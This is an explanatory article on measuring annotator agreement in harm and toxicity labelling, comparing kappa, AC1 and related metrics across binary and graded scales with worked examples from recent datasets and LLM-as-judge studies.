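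Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in all but trivial tables with three or more categories, merging some pair raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. Merging a pair raises kappa if the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreements between the two categories is above the ratio for the whole table, and lowers it if the ratio is below. Over the whole table, Ana and Ben have 30 disagreements where chance predicts 55.5, a ratio of 0.54. They split between mild and severe on 10 comments where chance predicts 7.5, a ratio of 1.33, so merging those two categories raises kappa considerably. For none and mild the ratio is 16 to 30, or 0.53, so merging them lowers kappa, but only by a hundredth. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, extended the result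 to larger groups of annotators.

Merging categories can change kappa a lot. In one of Warrens's examples, a table of the occupational status of British fathers and sons in five classes, kappa is 0.18. Successive mergers of neighbouring classes raise it to 0.41, and a different series of mergers lowers it to −0.28. The second series combines classes that are not neighbours, which nobody would do with a severity scale. But binarising a severity scale still requires choosing a cut, and that choice alone can change kappa substantially.

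Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, showed that linearly weighted kappa is an average of the binary kappas at every possible cut, each weighted by one minus its chance agreement. For Ana and Ben that is (0.48 × 0.58 + 0.255 × 0.45) / 0.735, which gives the same 0.54 as before. An average can't exceed its largest member, so every graded scale has at least one cut where the binary kappa is at least as high as the linearly weighted one. Warrens illustrates the result with two pathologists who sorted 118 tissue slides into five stages of disease. Their weighted kappa is 0.65, and the four possible cuts give 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. A researcher who picks the cut after looking at the data can therefore always report that binary labels agreed at least as well as graded ones.

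Some published conclusions overlook how much the choice of coefficient affects measured agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of language models' safety in South Asian languages, compares human verdicts with those of GPT-4o. It reports that average kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.67 with weighting, and concludes that safety judgements are "even more reliable" under weighted evaluation. But both calculations used the same verdicts, and kappa rose only because weighting gave credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe".

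### When one answer dominates

Harm is usually rare in annotated texts, and a rare class can lower kappa even when annotators almost always agree. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026), a study from outside harm annotation, shows an extreme case. The language model GPT-5 described the tone of each Reddit comment with a single adjective, such as "sarcastic". Three experts rated the adjectives for 207 comments on a four-level scale from exact to wrong. The researchers merged the top two levels into "accepted" and the bottom two into "rejected".

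Any two of the experts agreed on about 95% of these binary verdicts, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. The experts accepted almost everything. (The paper puts the share at 96.6%, but the experts' totals come to 95.7%, and only that figure reproduces the published kappa.) When 95.7% of labels are positive, kappa's formula expects agreement on 91.7% of items by chance. That leaves little room to do better:

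(0.9485 − 0.9168) / (1 − 0.9168) = 0.38.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 for such cases. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. If there are K categories and π_k is the average share of labels in category k, then AC1 takes chance agreement to be

(1 / (K − 1)) × Σ π_k (1 − π_k).

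With two categories, AC1's chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). For the tone ratings this is 0.0832, so AC1 is (0.9485 − 0.0832) / (1 − 0.0832) = 0.944. The same verdicts therefore give 0.38 or 0.944, depending on which coefficient is used.

For binary labels, Fleiss' kappa's and AC1's estimates of chance agreement always add up to 1. As the labels concentrate in one class, kappa's estimate rises and AC1's falls, so the two are equal only when the labels split evenly. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on this paradox of kappa, points out that AC1's estimate can never exceed 0.5, even if some annotators answer completely at random.

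Wen and colleagues regard their kappa as artificially low, which is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether GPT-5's adjectives are acceptable in general. But the low kappa also reflects poor agreement on which adjectives to reject, despite excellent agreement on which to accept. The first expert rejected 8 adjectives and the second rejected 9, and they disagreed on 11 comments, so they can have rejected only 3 of the same adjectives. In harm annotation the rare class is generally the one that matters, and AC1 can exceed 0.9 even when annotators seldom pick out the same harmful items.

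AC1 does not make schemes comparable either. For Ana and Ben it is 0.58 on three levels, 0.62 if mild is merged with severe, and 0.81 if mild is merged with none. Merging mild with none looked worst by kappa but looks best by AC1, by a wide margin. In the tone study, exact agreement between pairs of experts was 85% to 89% on four levels and about 95% on two. But AC2, the weighted version of Gwet's coefficient, was 0.963 on four levels, slightly higher than the binary AC1, though the confidence intervals overlap. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of these measures, warns that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared with each other, and that the usual labels for levels of kappa, such as "substantial", do not apply to AC1.

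When a label is very rare, any agreement coefficient can be nearly meaningless. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, had four annotators label the same 158 segments of Punjabi songs, each about 30 seconds long. For casteism, Fleiss' kappa was −0.0016, which would usually mean that agreement was no better than chance. But the same value would result if one annotator marked one segment as casteist and nobody marked anything else, in which case percent agreement would be 99.7%. For harmful religious content, kappa is undefined because all the labels were the same. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports raw agreement above 97% on which tweets were scams, but a lowered kappa, partly because scams were rare.

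### When the same people give both kinds of answer

If different people give the binary and graded judgements, a difference in agreement may come from the people rather than the scheme. Several studies avoid this problem by collecting both from the same annotators.

In the earliest of these studies, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 56 internet users 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. For each tweet, participants first said whether it was hate speech, then whether Twitter should ban it, and finally how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all three questions in both groups, so agreement was low on both the yes-or-no questions and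 the scale. The researchers suggest that hate speech should perhaps not be a binary decision, but their results offer little evidence that people agree more when they rate by degree.

The definition, which came from Twitter's rules, did not consistently raise agreement, but it did change the answers about banning. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not, and they gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions only 3.6% of the time. They seem to have used the definition to answer both questions.

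In the Punjabi song study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for whether a segment was toxic and 0.57 for how severe it was, but this difference is not evidence that the yes-or-no question made annotators more consistent, because the two labels depend on each other. The severity label had four codes, for mild, moderate, severe and "not applicable", and annotators had to use "not applicable" for every segment they had called non-toxic. Merging the three levels of severity therefore gives exactly the toxicity label, so the difference is a real example of the effect in Ana and Ben's table. The 0.57 also includes agreement about which segments are not toxic, so it does not measure how well annotators tell mild toxicity from severe.

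*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case because it reports several figures for one set of grades. The project studied whether AI models act on misinformation, such as a false notice that a fee is due. In an early part of it, two annotators graded the same 60 replies from a language model. A reply got 0 if it ignored, corrected or declined the false claim, 1 if it endorsed the claim as fact, and 2 if it told the user to take the action that causes the loss, such as paying the fee.

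The annotators gave the same grade to 70% of the replies. Kappa was 0.54 without weights and 0.67 with linear weights. When the researchers merged grades 1 and 2 into one label meaning "acted on the false claim", kappa rose to 0.93. Only two of the 18 disagreements were between grade 0 and a higher grade.

The paper gives no kappa for the other possible cut, between grade 2 and the rest, but Warrens's averaging rule lets us estimate it. For the average to be 0.67 when one cut has 0.93, the other must have between about 0.33 and 0.40. So one binary label was far more reliable than the three-point scale, while another made from the same grades was clearly less reliable. The annotators could tell whether a reply went along with a false claim, but not reliably whether it went as far as directing the user to the loss, which is arguably more serious. Kanaan and colleagues say they chose the merged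 label after collecting the data, because of its agreement, and they draw no conclusions from the share of replies graded 2.

A second set of labels in the same project shows the same pattern. Two annotators sorted 60 AI-written news items into four categories of truthfulness with a kappa of only 0.15, but agreed perfectly on which items were problematic. They disagreed only about whether unproblematic items were true or unverifiable, so binarising removed a distinction that didn't matter to the question.

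Merging labels does not always raise agreement. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) had annotators rate replies to hateful posts on a scale with five options. The researchers suspected that some annotators treated all the negative options as equivalent, so they merged the options into "positive" and "non-positive". Kappa rose for nearly every quality rated, but not for how well the reply corrected factual errors, which had shown the highest agreement on the full scale.

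In some other studies, the hard part was deciding whether harm was present. For *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), two psychology professors and two doctoral students labelled texts. They agreed on the yes-or-no question of whether a text was stigmatising 66% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.40. For stigmatising texts, they agreed less often on whether the text expressed stigma or described the experience of it (61%), but AC1 was higher, at 0.54. For texts that all four considered stigmatising, AC1 reached 0.89 on whether the stigma lay in beliefs, feelings or behaviour. These finer labels cover kinds of stigma, not degrees, and the 0.89 comes from a small set of texts on which the annotators already agreed. The researchers also deliberately looked for difficult cases in later rounds. Even so, people can find it easier to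 say what kind of harm a text contains than whether it is harmful enough to count.

In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of 400 Reddit posts about cancer, two annotators agreed strongly on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85, AC1 0.90) but only weakly on how risky it was (kappa 0.30, AC1 0.32). The two coefficients for risk are so close that a dominant class cannot explain the low agreement. But the questions differ in more than the number of possible answers, because an expert can check a claim about cancer against medical knowledge, while its risk depends on who reads it and what they do next.

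*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, reports higher agreement figures for graded scores than for binary labels. Alpha was 0.63 for how harmful a prompt was and between 0.43 and 0.56 for several dimensions of severity, while the average kappa for labeling a model's response harmful or safe was 0.31. Prompts and responses are different material, so the gap is not evidence against binary labels themselves, but it does mean that a simple answer format cannot make a subtle question easy. Agreement on the responses was lowest for pity and erasure, harms that seldom involve hostile words.

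These studies give no good evidence that asking a yes-or-no question makes people judge more alike. In most cases where binary labels showed higher agreement on the same items, the researchers had derived those labels from finer ones. When annotators did answer two separate questions, the questions were about different things.

### Does higher agreement mean better labels?

Researchers who treat agreement as a sign of quality argue that results can't be reproduced if the labels depend on who gave them. Krippendorff's standard for content analysis, which Ross and colleagues apply, therefore treats annotators as interchangeable. If an evaluation reports that 12% of a system's outputs are harmful, a different panel should get about the same figure. Otherwise, the figure depends on the panel as much as on the system.

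On this view, agreement shows that a definition is usable. Baes and colleagues studied their disagreements after each of the earlier rounds and found that many concerned texts that discuss stigma without displaying it. They wrote rules to separate the two kinds of text. Language models had been labelling far too many texts as stigmatising, and they did this less when the researchers later gave them the rules. A distinction that can be written down for others to apply is worth having, and the researchers discovered that they lacked this one because their agreement was poor.

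Kanaan and colleagues' merged label has a similar practical merit, because their result depended little on which annotator did the grading. They used the label to test whether a warning message makes models less likely to act on false claims. Without the message, the odds of acting were 3.5 times as high according to one annotator's grades and 3.1 times as high according to the other's.

Researchers can raise agreement in ways that make the labels worse. They can drop difficult items, tell annotators to answer "no" when in doubt, or recruit people who think alike. Suppose ten people judge a pitying comment about a wheelchair user. Two of them are disabled and say it is harmful, while the other eight say it is not. The majority label is "not harmful", and 29 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, or 64%. If the researcher replaces the two disabled annotators with two more people like the other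 eight, agreement rises to 100%. The label is still "not harmful", but the data no longer include any judgments from disabled people.

*DisaBench* suggests that this happens in practice. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability, so at least some of their disagreement had a source other than carelessness, although a panel of four is too small to separate group differences from personal ones. The way researchers settled disputes also affected the harm rate. Two annotators judged each response, and they agreed on 382, of which 17.5% were harmful. A fifth person then decided the disputed ones, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%. Almost half of the responses finally labelled harmful therefore got that label from one person. Leaving out the disputed responses would have removed many of the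 subtle cases and made the models seem safer, even though the results would have looked cleaner.

Majority votes can also hide disagreement, as they did in the autism dataset, where annotators' objections disappeared from the final labels. Often there is no majority because only one person labelled the item. In the Punjabi dataset, 93% of the segments had only one annotator. If toxic labels were about as common among the jointly labelled segments as in the whole dataset, a kappa of 0.65 means that two annotators would differ on about one segment in seven. Readers can't see such differences in most of the dataset because each segment has only one person's label.

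Low agreement between individuals is also compatible with a very stable result for the group. Ross and colleagues calculated, for each tweet, the share of each group that called it hate speech. Despite the very low alphas, these shares had a correlation of 0.895 between the two groups, one of which had seen a definition while the other had not. Averaging explains how this can happen. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in psychological measurement, the average of n judgements has a reliability of

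nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of a single judgement. If r is 0.2, one person's answer is worth little, but the average of 25 people has a reliability of 0.86. The tweets in that study had a fairly reproducible degree of perceived hatefulness that no individual's yes or no could reveal.

The importance of low agreement thus depends on how many people judge each item and how their answers are used. Low agreement is a serious problem with one annotator per item, but it may be harmless with 25 if the researcher wants the average view. The average does not represent a minority whose view consistently differs from it, and a larger panel with the same composition will only estimate the same average more precisely.

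Warrens cautions that merging categories to get a better coefficient may produce a scale that is more reliable but lacks face validity, meaning that it no longer looks like a measure of what the researcher set out to study. In the example of the misleading notices, the reliable label groups a reply that repeats a false claim with one that tells the user to hand over a password. It is adequate for counting how often the notices mislead a model, but not how often the model does damage.

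### What a fair comparison would report

To test whether a yes-or-no question itself changes agreement, a researcher would use the same items for every scheme and randomly assign each annotator to one scheme, because someone who has just called a tweet hate speech is unlikely to then rate it 1 out of 6 for offensiveness. Ross and colleagues randomly assigned people to see a definition or not, but everyone answered all three questions in the same order. The wording should also stay constant. "Is this comment ableist?" and "How ableist is this comment?" differ in little except the number of possible answers, but between "Is this hate speech?" and "How offensive is this?" the concept being judged changes too.

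The schemes then need a common outcome, since their raw agreement figures aren't comparable. One option is to convert the graded scores to binary labels and compare their agreement with that of people who answered yes or no from the start. If both groups agree equally well, the advantage of binary labels came only from reducing the scale to two categories. The researcher has to fix the cutoff before seeing the data or report the results for every cutoff. The study of hate speech moderation does something similar for its scam label, repeating the analysis with rules that range from one annotator flagging a tweet to all three flagging it. An outcome from outside the annotation is better still, such as whether each scheme ranks a set of AI systems in the same order as a separate, much larger panel does.

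Confidence intervals would show that most of the published differences mean little. By a common approximation, the 95% interval for Ana and Ben's three-level kappa runs from about 0.30 to 0.62, and the one for their better binary kappa from about 0.42 to 0.75. If these figures came from two separate experiments with 100 comments each, nobody could tell whether the schemes differed. Rare labels make kappas even harder to compare. In one check by Kanaan and colleagues, two people answered four yes-or-no questions about 50 items and disagreed once on each question. Kappa was 0.79 for three of the questions and 0.66 for the fourth, only because the less common answer was slightly rarer there.

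Such intervals usually account only for the choice of items, but the choice of annotators can matter more. The binary kappas in *DisaBench* ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, apparently depending on the pair of annotators. That range is several times wider than the difference between schemes in most of these studies, so a comparison needs many annotators per scheme as well as many items.

Finally, some annotators should judge the same items again after a few weeks, so the researcher can tell random error from settled opinion. If two people give the same binary label 80% of the time but each repeats their own earlier answer only 82% of the time, nearly all of their disagreement is noise. A new scheme might bring different people's answers closer together without making each person more consistent over time. The researcher would then have to decide whether the lost differences were worth keeping.

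## What does a graded score record that a binary label loses?

Merging "mild" with "severe" can raise agreement, but it erases a difference that graded scores are meant to record. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* uses a five-point toxicity scale. If a researcher counts everything above the lowest point as toxic, a comment one step above harmless gets the same label as an extremely toxic one. If only the top two points count as toxic, milder comments get the same label as harmless ones. A graded score keeps these comments distinct whichever threshold the researcher chooses. The difference matters in AI evaluation when two systems each fail on a tenth of their prompts, but one makes condescending remarks and the other makes threats.

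A rough calculation shows the size of the loss. Suppose severity follows a normal distribution and every annotator applies the same threshold perfectly. The share of the variation in severity that a yes-or-no label captures is then

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the proportion of items above the threshold and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that threshold. If half the items are harmful, the label captures 64% of the variation. If a tenth are, it captures only 34%, because it treats the other nine-tenths as identical.

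A binary label loses the most information on borderline cases. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around such cases, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI system on a scale from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for a request for help with child trafficking. A language model had written eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to plainly harmful, and the researchers selected mainly from the middle. People disagreed most about prompts at middle to fairly high levels of harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since scores that average 5 out of 100 cannot spread as widely as scores that average 50. But safety datasets that contain mostly clear-cut cases, as Li and colleagues say existing ones do, will make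 binary labels look more adequate than they are.

### What goes wrong with scales

A scale gives annotators more ways to express a judgement, but also more ways to differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Some people choose the ends of the scale and others stay near the middle. Removing the midpoint doesn't solve this problem, because it forces people with no clear view to pick a side.

Even a consistent difference between two people's scores is hard to interpret. In *PluriHarms*, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores on average, while men and more educated or more liberal people gave lower ones. These groups may have perceived different amounts of harm, or attached different numbers to the same amount. Researchers can subtract each person's average and adjust for the spread of their scores, but this also removes any real difference in how much harm people perceive.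 Mishra and colleagues add that people often use scales too irregularly for such simple corrections.

Scores also depend on what annotators have been thinking about. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had some annotators talk to a chatbot about their own experiences before they rated ambiguous posts on immigration, religion and gender. This group rated 17.3% of the posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% for a group that went straight to the task. The conversation may have brought relevant knowledge to mind, or led annotators to guess what the researchers wanted to hear.

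The same person's standards can drift as well. After an hour of rating violent threats, an annotator may give a 1 to an insult they would have given a 2 at the start. A yes-or-no threshold can also drift, but a five-point scale has four thresholds that can move. Shuffling the items for each annotator keeps drift from skewing the scores of the same items every time, and repeating a few early items at the end helps researchers detect it.

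Finally, the steps between scores may not be equal. Suppose one system's three responses score 2, 2 and 2, and another's score 0, 1 and 4. The first has the higher average harm score, 2 against 1.67. But if a 4 covers incitement to violence, and people consider it five times as bad as a 2, the second system is worse. Averaging treats the steps as equal, although annotators may have used the numbers only to rank responses.

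### Do higher scores mean more severe harm?

Mishra and colleagues developed a way to test whether annotators' scores follow severity. In their model, annotator j perceives an item's hidden severity V as f_j(V), where f_j differs from person to person. The annotator gives a score S from 0 to K, and the probability of a score of at least k never falls as perceived severity rises. Unlike many statistical models of ratings, this one does not require everyone's perceptions to fit a common scale.

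An annotator who responds to severity should satisfy two conditions. The first is ordering. Items with a higher score should be at least as likely to exceed any given severity t:

P(V > t | S = s₁) ≥ P(V > t | S = s₂) whenever s₁ > s₂.

The other is discrimination. Items above a given severity should be at least as likely to get a high score as items below it:

P(S ≥ s | V > t) ≥ P(S ≥ s | V ≤ t).

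Because V is hidden, the test needs a yes-or-no reference U in its place, where U equals 1 for unsafe items. U can come from trained annotators who follow detailed guidelines, or from the crowd, excluding the group under test. When it comes from the crowd, the researchers convert the crowd's scores to yes or no at each possible cutoff and average the results.

Monotonic Precision Area (MPA) measures ordering. Precision(s) is the proportion of items with score s that the reference calls unsafe, and it should rise with s. For each score, the method calculates

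Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max Precision(j)], summed over i = 0 to s − 1, where the maximum covers all scores j from 0 to i.

A score therefore gains credit when its precision is higher than that of the scores below it, and loses credit when a lower score has higher precision. MPA is the sum of Y(s) over all scores, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Negative sums count as 0.

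Weighted Recall Area (WRA) measures discrimination. Recall(s) is the proportion of unsafe items that received score s, and

WRA = Σ P(S < s | U = 0) × Recall(s), summed over all scores.

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures. The overall result is the harmonic mean of MPA and WRA, which is low if either is low.

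### An annotator who uses only the ends

Suppose three annotators score the same ten items from 0 to 4, and the reference calls five of the items unsafe.

| | Scores for safe items | Scores for unsafe items | MPA | WRA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Ben | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Cleo | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

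Ana gives only scores of 0 and 4 and is always right. Her score of 0 has a precision of 0 and her score of 4 has a precision of 1. The unused scores contribute nothing, so only the step from 0 to 4 earns credit. The published code counts this step once, which gives a total of 1 and an MPA of 1/6. Her WRA is perfect because she scored every unsafe item above every safe one. Ben gave a safe item a 3 and an unsafe one a 2, yet his overall result is three times as high as hers.

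Ana deserves her low MPA only if the items differ in severity, in which case her answers left out information that the scale was meant to collect. But the same answers on a scale with only 0 and 1 would have given her an MPA of 1. MPA can therefore be used to compare annotators who use the same scale, but not to decide whether a five-point scale is better than a binary label.

Suppose Cleo decides correctly whether each item is safe, then picks at random from 0, 1 and 2 for safe items and from 3 and 4 for unsafe ones. Against a single yes-or-no reference she gets full marks, although her scores contain no more information about severity than Ana's. Such a reference can't show whether the items she scored 4 are worse than those she scored 3. Random scores like hers are less likely to get full marks on the actual tests, which use several expert answers for each item or several cutoffs on the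 crowd's scores. If experts split over mild violations and agree on severe ones, scores of 4 can have higher precision than scores of 3.

### What the test found

The first dataset consists of AI-generated images and the prompts that produced them. Crowd annotators of two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups scored them from 0 to 4, and five experts labeled each one yes or no, following written guidelines. The second dataset consists of the 107,620 comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. The researchers grouped the annotators of these comments by age, sexuality and the importance of religion in their lives.

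For the images, Mishra and colleagues calculated results for ten demographic groups against the expert reference. The range of results across those groups differs clearly by type of violation.

| Violation | MPA | WRA | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.34–0.52 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Violence | 0.25–0.31 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Bias | 0.18–0.29 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.27–0.37 |

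Random scoring that used all five points equally often would give a WRA of 0.40, so a value near 0.5 is a modest result. Bias, the category closest to ableism or hatefulness, also has the weakest ordering. A higher bias score is therefore only weak evidence that the experts would consider an image worse.

Latinx and East Asian annotators had the lowest MPA against the expert reference, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did, while their intermediate scores matched the experts' judgements less closely. When the rest of the crowd supplied the reference, Black annotators had the lowest MPA and WRA. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole misses harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, whereas the expert guidelines may cover them. A low MPA or WRA can therefore reflect a fault in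 the reference, and the researchers warn against using it to exclude a group.

Some of the paper's finer comparisons are weak. It describes Latinx and Black annotators as the most responsive ethnic groups on bias and suggests that the guidelines reflect their experiences. But the harmonic means for Black and White annotators (0.296 and 0.294) differ by less than the reported margin of error, and Black annotators had the lowest WRA of the five ethnic groups.

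In the toxicity data, LGBTQ+ annotators and annotators who considered religion important had a lower MPA, while those aged 18 to 24 had the highest overall results. Scores were again compared with those of the rest of the crowd, so these results measure how closely each group's scores resemble the majority's.

Standard rank correlations would have missed many of these differences, because they follow WRA closely but reflect MPA only weakly. When simulated annotators gave 0 to most items and random positive scores to the severe ones, their WRA and rank correlations hardly changed, but their MPA fell sharply. A researcher who checks only whether scores correlate with a yes-or-no reference may therefore collect five-point scores that contain little more information than binary labels.

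### How many points are useful?

If severity follows a normal distribution and annotators place the cutoffs between levels as well as possible, a binary label captures 64% of the variation in severity, a three-level scale 81%, a five-level scale 92% and a seven-level scale 96%. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra levels. But real annotators don't place their cutoffs ideally, and each extra level gives them another chance to differ.

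Survey researchers have studied for decades how many points a rating scale should have, without agreeing on a number. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews this research. Some studies found that more points made people's answers more consistent across related questions, while others found that very fine scales made them less consistent. Comparisons also haven't shown that a continuous scale is reliably better than one with a fixed set of points.

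Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, one of them about toxicity. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. If one annotator consistently scores higher than another, this measure counts the gap as disagreement. The correlation for the twelve students' average score was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single student's score would have a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, respectively.

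The drop in reliability on the 0–10 scale comes mainly from the men. The reliability of the six women's average was 0.933 on 0–5 and 0.932 on 0–10, while that of the six men's average fell from 0.904 to 0.836. With so few people, one or two unusual annotators could explain the men's drop. Annotators could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the range of the numbers and not the number of possible answers.

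The same students' average scores correlated most strongly with those of six language models on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. For the 25 toxicity items, the correlations were 0.862, 0.832 and 0.834, in the same order. These differences are too small to justify a general preference for 0–5.

A more basic limit is how precisely people can judge harm. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the *PluriHarms* ratings for prompts that mean the same but use different words, and found three pairs, with 281 cases in which one person had rated both prompts. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating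 boron and suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters without technical knowledge may have mistaken the second request for ordinary engineering, so some of these differences may come from misunderstanding rather than unstable views about harm.

If the differences were normally distributed, they would correspond to a random error of roughly 10 to 15 points in each score. When scales are stretched to 0–100, neighbouring points are 25 apart on a five-point scale and 10 apart on an eleven-point scale. By this estimate, a single annotator can make some use of eleven points, but a 101-point scale records distinctions that the same person would often not repeat. The estimate is based on only three pairs of prompts, so it may not generalize.

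The same person can also give identical content very different scores on different occasions. In a separate dataset, one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which someone had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real opinion. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't measure how common the problem is.

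In *PluriHarms*, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But a filter for consistency may select strict annotators as well as careful ones, since someone who gives 100 to every dangerous prompt will look perfectly consistent. The difference in ratings therefore doesn't prove that careful people see more harm.

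A binary question would hide some of this noise, since scores of 60 and 95 may both become "harmful". But the person who scored the reactor prompts 100 and 0 would probably still have contradicted themselves.

### The numbers printed on the scale

People read the numbers on a rating scale as part of the question. In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (1991), described by Jo and colleagues, respondents saw a scale with the same verbal endpoints, numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. They chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative. A 0 suggests that a quality is absent, while a −5 suggests that its opposite is present. This is awkward for rating harm, which has no obvious opposite. Poletto and colleagues' scale, which runs from +1 to −3, mixes the two meanings.

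Language models that score texts have the same difficulty. Jo and colleagues asked five models to rate texts on 16 scales that differed in range and in whether they allowed negative numbers and fractions. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into low, middle and high categories. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts into a different category. For toxicity, between 29% and 40% of comments changed category, depending on the feature. Models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" even on a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 is the midpoint, so the conversion gave harmless comments moderately toxic scores.

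*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared toxicity ratings from ten models with ratings from people. Fifteen annotators had rated each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and the models rated the same sentences on four numeric ranges. Changing only the range shifted a model's average rating by up to 0.93 points on the human scale. Ratings on the range from −3 to 3 were 0.31 points too high on average. Among the other three ranges, the choice made a difference of only 0.07 points.

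Their results favour the finer ranges, 0–1 and 0–100, over 1–7 and −3 to 3, which seems to contradict the preference for 0–5 in Li, Zhao and colleagues. But the coarser pair includes the scale with negative numbers, so the pair's poor average is weak evidence of how many points are best.

The studies also differ on whether fuller instructions help. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that long prompts explaining each score and giving examples reduced the problem, while Jo and colleagues found that rubrics made almost no difference. Those rubrics divided toxicity into several dimensions for the model to consider but did not define each score. Anyone comparing human and automated scores should at least give both judges the same range, start it at 0 for "no harm" and describe each point.

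### Degree or consensus?

Graded scores also show what kind of disagreement produced an average. Suppose five people rate a comment's offensiveness as 0 for no, 1 for maybe or 2 for yes. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 average 0.8, and so do scores of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The raters disagree sharply about the first comment, while most of them consider the second borderline.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, measure this difference with an Opposition Index,

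2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where the three terms are the proportions of annotators who chose the low, high and middle parts of the scale. The index is 0.8 for the first comment and 0 for the second. They also trained models to predict from a text alone how widely its ratings would spread, using datasets on offensiveness, hate speech and toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual spread was between about 0.3 and 0.45. The models did worst on the most divisive texts, predicting an index of about 0.4 where the true value was close to 1.

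A model trained on the same ratings reduced to two classes ranked texts by disagreement almost as well as the best graded versions, with correlations of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.29 on the three datasets, against 0.39, 0.45 and 0.31. On toxicity, however, its squared error was about twice as large. Binary data can thus help predict which texts people will disagree about, but they are less useful for predicting how far apart the scores will be.

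A number between 0 and 1 may look like a graded score even when it comes from binary answers. In a widely used dataset from Jigsaw, a technology group at Google, up to ten people rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Jo and colleagues explain that the published toxicity score is the proportion who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". The score counts both answers equally, even though the annotators were asked about degree.

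The share of annotators who label a comment harmful measures consensus. Suppose ten people rate the severity of two comments from 0 to 4, and any rating above 0 counts as a vote for "harmful". All ten give a crude insult a 1. Six give a veiled threat a 4, and the other four don't recognise the threat and give it a 0. The insult has a vote share of 1.0 and an average severity of 1, while the threat has a vote share of 0.6 and an average severity of 2.4. A moderator who starts with the highest vote share will review the insult first.

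Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, has the same kind of output. Its documentation, quoted in a GitHub discussion, defines the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a comment is three times as toxic as one with 0.3. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists "Severe Toxicity" as a separate attribute, but under the same definition its score is the likelihood that a reader would call the comment severely toxic.

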